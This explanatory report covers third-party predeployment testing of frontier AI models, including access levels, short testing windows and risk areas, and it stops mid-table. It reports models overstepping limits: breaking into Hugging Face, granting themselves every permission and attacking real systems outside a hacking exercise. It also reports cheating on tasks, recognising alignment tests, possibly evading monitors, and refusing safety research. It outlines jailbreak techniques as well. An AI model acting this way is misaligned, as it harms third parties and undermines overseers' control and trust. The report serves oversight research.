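# Third-party predeployment evaluations of frontier AI models: what they cover and what they cannot show about long-running behaviour

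## What third-party predeployment evaluation is and who does it

A third-party predeployment evaluation is a test of an AI model that an organisation independent of the model's developer runs before the public can use it. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers look for abilities and tendencies that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people in charge. The developer usually publishes a summary of the results in a system card, its report on a new model's tests and safeguards.

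Outside testing supplements the developer's own. Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, that it ran most of the evaluations itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and to add expertise "where appropriate". The UK government's AI Security Institute listed broader aims in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: independent checks on company claims, feedback that improves safeguards, and early warning for the state. It also judged the science too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. METR, a nonprofit that has tested more frontier models than most evaluators, stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or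 provided meaningful oversight.

"Predeployment" means before public release, but a developer's staff may have been working with the model for some time by then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

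### From agreement to release

Outside assessors who work with OpenAI first sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the terms. Under these terms, the outputs of any unreleased model are confidential, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Evaluators also take their own precautions. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename.

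Next the developer gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training (Anthropic calls these snapshots). The checkpoint may differ from the version the developer releases. Some evaluators also get a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, because a refusal can hide an ability. Some can read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. The amount of access, and the number of days or weeks it lasts, vary a good deal between evaluations.

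A few years ago, testing mostly meant putting questions to a chatbot and grading the answers. Much of it now concerns agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent needs software, called a scaffold (OpenAI prefers "harness"), to supply the model with tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold makes a large difference to the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a scaffold that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes with a simpler scaffold.

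Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators also rewrite prompts, adjust settings, get round safeguards and sometimes give the model extra training. This takes time, and nobody knows when it is finished. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

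A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. Hacking tests can measure either. In a "capture the flag" exercise, which tests capability, the evaluator tells the agent to break into a target computer and find a hidden string of text. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK institute built simulated hacking challenges that mainly tested propensity. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and the institute wanted to see whether Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would attack systems outside the exercise. Methods for measuring propensity are less settled. OpenAI's playbook covers capabilities and safeguards in some detail but leaves propensity, in a footnote, for later work.

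Because time is short, the UK institute does as much as it can before the model arrives, including designing and reviewing the experiments and drafting the report's structure. Its staff begin with automated tests and move to slower manual testing, including attacks by human experts, if something looks worrying. They aim to report to the developer before release.

The developer decides what happens after the evaluation. Anthropic says that external testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, which gives testers much less power than a veto would. The developer summarizes the evaluation in the system card, and the evaluator may publish a longer report after the developer reviews it, as METR did for GPT-5 and Apollo Research did for OpenAI's o1.

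Some work that companies count as third-party assessment involves no independent testing. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated how dangerous they could become if a malicious user retrained them. It asked outsiders to review its method and results, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. In another arrangement, biology experts try their own scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice. Both are useful, but readers who see an outside organisation named in a system card should check whether it ran its own tests.

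### The evaluators and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It specialises in autonomy, including how long a task an agent can complete without help and how far AI could take over AI research. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. SecureBio covers biology and built the Virology Capabilities Test. Irregular assesses offensive hacking. Gray Swan tests resistance to prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

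Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomy and weak safeguards, and it can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits both bodies with work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse that led to concrete improvements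 in its systems.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while funding for the private groups varies. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. The UK institute is among METR's funders, so the evaluators are not entirely separate from one another. METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

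Refusing payment removes one pressure on an evaluator, but a larger one remains because an outside group cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thought that short testing windows and limited access resulted from this problem. That seems right, and the problem affects even evaluators with no commercial interests.

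### From GPT-4 to the arrangements of 2026

The practice is only a few years old. In March 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals, published its work on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Its main concern was whether a model could survive and spread without human help. *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an Asterisk interview about that work, puts the danger threshold at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself autonomously, "assuming no human resistance". Models that crossed it would need some other safety argument before anyone scaled them up.

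Few outside evaluations followed at first. In 2024 critics complained that the leading companies barely used outside evaluators, and that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had standing access to unreleased models. METR's list of evaluation reports supports their complaint. The next entry after March 2023 is from August 2024 and covers GPT-4o, which the public had been using since May. There were exceptions, such as Google, which gave several outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks in early 2024 and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

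Governments did much to change this. The UK institute began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the US institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, partly from a view that research on the most general models should not be left to the labs alone. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The US and UK institutes also agreed to test models jointly. In November 2024, ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, founded an international network of such institutes, which is now called NAAIMES (2026) and works on shared measurement methods.

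By 2025 outside testing was routine for some developers. METR published six reports that year with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three more on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement. Such testing was not guaranteed, however. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's tests appeared in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Mythos 5.1 had been released without them. The institute had been able to test Mythos 5. Later that month Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the US government wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. The White House had finished its own voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models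 remains hidden*.

Third-party evaluation is moving towards longer and closer contact with labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026. On 6 December, leading labs were reported to have agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set January dates for control standards, which means the auditors are due before the standards.

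### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

People in this field use "long-horizon" for two different things, and much confusion about what evaluations show comes from mixing them up.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. An agent with a time horizon of six hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person six hours. The time horizon measures difficulty in hours of human labour, so the agent itself might finish such a task in forty minutes or take all night.

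The other is the length of the run, measured by how long the agent itself operates. Long-horizon behaviour is what an agent does over many hours, days or weeks of continuous or repeated operation. For example, in one of OpenAI's simulations of Astra at work inside the company, a user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix the tests, request review and merge the changes. Each run might be too small a job to add to a time horizon, but the helper has no set end date. Without asking first, Astra gave it every available permission across its chat, source-control and task-system connections and turned off approval for individual actions. A mistake like that would affect every later run until somebody noticed.

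The two are related, since an agent that can handle harder tasks will probably be left alone for longer. In a long run, the scaffold may also have to condense earlier work to keep the relevant parts available, a process that OpenAI calls compaction. But a high time horizon is not evidence that a model will behave well in its third week of operation, and a model with a low time horizon can still run for a month. OpenAI has used similar terms for both ideas. It listed "long horizon autonomy" among the areas that outsiders tested for GPT-5, and gave METR's time-horizon measurement as an example. Its 2026 playbook uses "longer-horizon behavior" in a sense much closer to the length of the run, warning that scaffolds which support it may change the kinds of unintended behaviour that evaluators need to watch for.

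The gap between predeployment testing and long-running use already matters in practice. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026. It included results from Apollo Research, which had tested a near-final version for three days. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

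## What access evaluators get, and for how long

Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and what it could learn also depended on the access OpenAI gave it. An evaluator who can only send requests and read answers can learn less than one who can also read the model's reasoning, switch off its safety filters or retrain it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for these differences. It divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The taxonomy draws on a survey of published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The paper covers tests for dangerous capabilities, so its scheme fits capability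 evaluations better than propensity evaluations.

### Three levels of access

With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Charnock and colleagues' definition also covers raw chain of thought, checkpoints from different points in training, helpful-only versions, and the ability to turn off the classifiers that screen requests and answers. Grey-box access also lets evaluators see part of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access adds full use of the activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, and of the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights would change its output.

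The taxonomy combines these depths with information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control over safety classifiers | System prompt, tools and permissions; topics in the training data; brief statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
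| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling and the classifiers' responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and training towards an objective the evaluator chooses | Adds a breakdown of the training data, the design of the scaffold and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

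The levels differ more clearly in depth of access than in time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, yet they give AL1 the same minimum time as AL2. They took that minimum from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. They also match the three levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

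Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies today. Its parts have precedents. Companies have let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust sampling and see log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers along with documented weaknesses. But these examples come from different companies and different years, and even a company that has offered each part may still be unwilling to offer them all together. AL3 is further off. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

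### What evaluators cannot conclude without each kind of access

Evaluators who test only an early checkpoint cannot conclude that their results hold for the released model, because later training may add abilities or change behaviour. But they need an early version to have much time for testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that surveyed AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. With both, an evaluator can build and debug tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat them on a launch candidate. Replicating the results later requires access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it.

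Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from evaluators. Training can make the model refuse, and separate classifiers can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. If a model with these safeguards gives no useful answer to forty questions about growing a dangerous virus, evaluators cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or the safeguards prevented an answer. This matters because someone may find a way around the safeguards after release. Evaluators can tell the difference by testing a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, but if they have only that version, they cannot judge how well the safeguards work. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the groups testing hacking and biology abilities access to models with and without safety mitigations. Evaluators who have only a model with safeguards can still count the refusals, and OpenAI recommends that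 they report how many samples refusals compromised.

Without the chain of thought, evaluators can see that a model failed a task but often can't tell whether it was trying. Good results are also harder to interpret without it. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on a test, and the model still answered correctly. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning also showed that it often recognised when its alignment was being tested. Apollo could have reported only the reassuring result if it had seen only the answers. Written reasoning may be incomplete, but it is the easiest way to learn why a model acted as it did.

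Prompting can miss an ability that a little training would bring out, so evaluators who cannot fine-tune a model cannot put a reliable upper limit on what it could do after fine-tuning. This matters most for open-weight models and models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users will have it.

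Access to log-probabilities mainly saves evaluators effort. Before a language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. Without them, evaluators have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often a model gives a certain answer. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate from a hundred attempts will typically be off by about three percentage points. When the answer is a single token, the log-probability gives the rate after one query. The gain is smaller for agents. An agent's behaviour over a long task depends on thousands of tokens and on how its surroundings respond at each step, so no single log-probability gives the chance that it will go wrong on, say, the fifth day of the task.

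Evaluators who see only a model's outputs can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they cannot rule out hidden behaviours that rare inputs would trigger. Charnock and colleagues think some of these flaws, such as backdoors (behaviours triggered by a secret cue), are very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training dataset. With access to activations, the model's internal values as it processes an input, evaluators can use probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns linked to lying or deliberate underperformance. The Future of Life Institute (2026) likewise argues that tests run only through an API (the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model) miss some systemic risks. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from open-weight models, and nobody yet knows how much white-box testing would add for the largest closed ones.

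Information about the model matters as much as access to it:

- Without details of the training data, evaluators may not be able to tell whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer.
- Without the developer's internal results, they cannot know whether their own findings conflict with what the company has already seen. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement costs a company little, but an evaluator has no means of checking it.
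- Without details of the safeguards, evaluators can report that they failed to break through, but they have little idea which weaknesses they missed.
- Without the deployment configuration, they cannot claim that the system they tested resembles the one people will use.

For agents that run for days, the deployment configuration is probably the most important of these. The taxonomy includes a list of tools and permissions at AL1 but the scaffold's design only at AL3. That seems too late, because an agent's performance depends so much on the scaffold that an evaluator who has to guess at it is testing a different system.

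The taxonomy surprisingly has no separate dimension for compute, the processing power available for the tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI points out in describing this result that a score that is still rising is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Evaluators who run out of budget while scores are still rising therefore cannot state an upper limit. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an evaluator can send, may also leave too few samples for a statistically meaningful result.

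Time limits what evaluators can do with every other kind of access. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with one to three weeks to rely on existing tests and basic prompting, and often to find only the obvious problems. Such evaluators rarely have time to design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that broke. If a model behaves in a way nobody prepared for, they may have nothing to report, which is roughly why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. More time and deeper access can partly replace each other. Log-probabilities, for instance, let evaluators get by with fewer samples, although extra documents are little use if they have no time to read them.

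The access window also limits how long any single test can run. In an eight-day window, a seven-day run leaves one day for setup and analysis, and no time to fix a bug and start again. A larger compute budget lets evaluators run more tests at once, but it doesn't let any of them run longer. Evaluators can simulate the passing of time, but they then have to show that a simulated month resembles a real one.

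### Documented testing windows

Developers and evaluators often don't publish how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the cases where they did. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so exact figures are best checked against the original documents. The table below gives a selection, with the three-day test of Astra from OpenAI's system card added at the end. The weekday counts are based on the stated dates or lengths and ignore public holidays.

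| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated window | Weekdays | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | Evaluator's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | About 5 | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 10 to 15 | System card; evaluator's report |
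| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US government center (CAISI) | One week | 5 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | System card |
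| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US government center (CAISI) | One week | 5 | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most | System card |

Access periods did not lengthen steadily as models became more capable. METR had the longest period in the table, three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Six months later, the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, down from eight calendar days with the model before it. Anthropic described its arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". The UK institute received an early version of that model seven days before launch.

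As miclchen warns, access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing, and models with a published window may not be typical of the rest. The version tested also matters, since METR's seven days of access to GPT-4.5 were to an earlier checkpoint. A group with a finished set of biology questions can learn a good deal in six weekdays, while a group looking for a new kind of deception may need that long to decide what to look for. The UK institute probably spent most of its three days running tests it had designed beforehand, which helps assess the risks it has prepared for.

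### What the 20-day figure requires

Both the EU Code and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 evaluation standard, mention 20 business days, but neither makes it a fixed minimum.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, commits companies that sign it to giving evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. How much time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives 20 business days or more only as an example, which it describes as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A signatory could argue that a well-established test needs less time, while a new method for studying long-running agents could need more.

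AEF-1 has a narrower condition. In the sentence miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". More generally, according to Charnock and colleagues, the standard calls for enough access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the claim an evaluator wants to make is sensible, but it leaves a lot to negotiation.

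Charnock and colleagues describe the Code as requiring 20 business days for most evaluations, but the Code's wording is weaker than that. Even under the weaker wording, the windows in the table look short. None reaches 20 weekdays, and most are under 10. GPT-5's window comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but METR described three weeks of work and had delivered preliminary results by 1 August. Some of the tests predate the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025.

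The promises about time, access, information and compute cover outside evaluators as well as a company's own staff. The compute must be enough for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs" and for repeats. When deciding what access to give, signatories must consider activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, while taking account of the security risks. They also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise, a company could study the tests and train its next model to pass them.

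Signatories can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and it must pose no materially different danger. A new flagship model would rarely qualify. The second is when a company searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are so few evaluators that this exemption could matter more than it appears to.

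The 20 working days would not be enough to observe a month of deployment. They span at most 28 calendar days, which must also include design, debugging and analysis, so an agent might run only once, for perhaps two weeks. Twenty days is reasonable for the tests that evaluators ran in 2025, most of which finish in hours, but nobody seems to have chosen it with week-long agents in mind.

### The access package for GPT-5.6 Sol

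OpenAI gave METR a fuller package for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that METR reported on in June 2026. According to METR (2026), it contained:

- the final checkpoint, through an API;
- a "railfree" version, without the usual guardrails;
- the raw chain of thought;
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the scaffold;
- updated answers to a METR questionnaire about key risk claims.

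OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved during internal use.

Each item addresses one of the doubts described above. Because METR had the final checkpoint, its results apply to the model that OpenAI released. The version without guardrails let METR distinguish refusals from inability, and the setup guide made it less likely that a poor scaffold would limit the model's performance. METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which is hard to detect from answers alone. The internal incidents were perhaps the most unusual item, since they came from real work that no short test could reproduce.

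Most of this access is still AL1 in the taxonomy, and METR's list includes no fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations. METR published the contents of the package but not the length of the testing window, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly METR could use its access. Even with this access, METR does not regard any of its time-horizon estimates for the model as robust, because the model cheated so often on its software tasks.

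OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, which METR found reassuring. But if monitoring catches less misbehaviour in later models, they may have improved or they may have learned to avoid the monitors. Even the access METR had here would not be enough to tell which. METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which another week with the API would not provide.

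### Why developers limit access, and the proposed answers

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Even without a copy, an evaluator with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, and researchers have used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven categories of security risk in outside evaluation, including theft, accidental exposure, compromised logins and access that persists after it should have ended. The project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier labs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert conclude that these risks remain poorly understood, so developers restrict access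 as a precaution and evaluators go without information they need.

An evaluator who stress-tests safety classifiers learns how to get past them, and those notes would be useful to an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge all of these risks but consider leaks of proprietary information unlikely.

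The remaining objections are practical. Company staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, and those with the right experience are often busy with the release. A longer test may delay that release. If the test starts earlier instead, the model may change so much before release that the results apply to a version the company never ships.

Many of the proposed solutions come from industries that have dealt with auditors for decades. Companies can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the material their role requires, and log every file they open. Companies can also restrict the most sensitive documents to a secure room on their own premises. For white-box tests, an API can let evaluators run experiments on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A single contact person and a standard set of terms would reduce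 the load on staff. OpenAI already works partly this way, providing models that are public or ready for production by default and giving deeper access, under strict security measures, when a test needs it.

Privacy-preserving tests would go further. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator's code could run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement, such as one about its training data, without revealing the data. These tools suit the problem well in principle but are not ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that they need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

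Security is a good reason to be careful with access to weights and gradients. It is a much weaker reason to limit a black-box test to three days, since a second week through the same API exposes little that the first did not. Longer access gives a thief more time to steal a login, but expiring accounts and logs reduce that risk. The short windows are probably due more to release dates and staffing, which developers can address by involving evaluators earlier and giving them a final round on the finished model.

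Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of expanded access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is less convincing, since companies' willingness to give the current level of access is weak evidence of how they would weigh deeper access.

European law now allows the regulator to demand more access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure when it carries out its own evaluation. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, set a deadline, and order the company to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers do not cover the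 tests that developers arrange themselves before a release, where evaluators still get whatever access the two sides agree on.

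## Which risks the tests cover and which they leave out

Outside evaluators specialise, so the risks they test before a release depend largely on which groups the developer invites. Most of their work falls into five areas.

| Risk area | What testers want to know | Outside groups that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Could the model help someone make a weapon? | SecureBio, the UK and US government institutes |
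| Cyberattack | Can it break into a network by itself? | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular |
| Autonomy and AI research | How much difficult work can it do without help, and could it speed up AI development? | METR |
| Deception and sabotage | Does it mislead its overseers or undermine their work? | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Resistance of safeguards | Can a user get past the model's refusals and filters? | UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan, hired attackers known as red teamers |

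Companies mostly test for other harms themselves. In its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic found that the model handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did.

### A typical test in each area

Biology tests range from question sets to exercises with human participants. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about laboratory work, and testers compare the model's score with expert virologists' scores. Leading models overtook the experts in 2025, so a high score no longer helps much in telling which new model is more dangerous.

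Exercises with people take longer but come closer to real misuse. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths, a group of metals. Both were probably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders scored the reports, partly on feasibility, and estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

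Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how worrying such results are. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. His complaint is fair, because the graders' estimate rose by almost 80% between two models released about seven weeks apart, and readers still cannot tell how close the next model will be to the threshold.

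Attacks on simulated networks are easier to grade because the simulation records how far the agent got. In July 2026 the UK institute reported testing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5 on three such networks. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, the agent could use 100 million tokens in each attempt. On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators have no agreed pass mark for these tests, but reliably completing a whole attack is worrying because an attacker with such an agent would no longer need the skills for each step.

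Testing on one network gives only a rough ranking of models, though. In its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities. "The Last Ones" may have been too easy to reveal that gap, or success on it may have depended on other skills.

A simple grader can also miss out-of-scope actions that a model takes during a run. The UK institute gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model had internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A grader that checked only for the flag would have recorded those runs as ordinary successes or failures.

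To test autonomy and AI research, METR gives agents difficult technical work. It reports testing Opus 5.5 on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition in which entrants rewrite training code so that a small language model reaches a set quality as fast as possible. Software can check the result, so grading needs little human judgement. Another task used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, to test a kind of reasoning that software cannot easily check.

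METR combines the speedrun score with other evidence to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, rather than treating a particular score as the threshold for danger. METR (2026) cited Mythos 5.2's strong speedrun performance as a main reason for calling it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

Much of the other evidence comes from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests. The assessment was independent in that METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had produced most of the measurements.

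METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. When it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

Tests for deception and sabotage give a model a chance to work against its overseers. In one test, the UK institute checked whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. One AI model plays the user and simulates the lab's systems, and another scores the transcript for signs of sabotage. Researchers then check the suspicious cases. Even one confirmed case would be concerning. The institute found none in four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. However, that snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused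 to do the research, which gave them fewer chances to sabotage it.

Safeguard tests look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI had the UK institute test the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and also ran campaigns with external red teamers. Testers usually start with a list of forbidden requests. They rewrite the requests, split them into innocent-looking parts or present them as legitimate work until the model answers. A person or another model then judges whether the answer would help an attacker, because a vague answer can look like a successful jailbreak. The most worrying result is a "universal" jailbreak, one method that works for nearly every request on the list. A jailbreak is also much more worrying if an expert can find it in an afternoon than if finding it takes months.

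### Claude Opus 5.5 beside two other releases

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and a group called Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested it. The table compares this outside testing with that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. A dash marks a missing detail.

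| Release | Outside tester | What it tested | Time | Version | What appeared in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | AI research ability, on five tasks | 10 business days | Pre-release model, through an API | METR's summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text |
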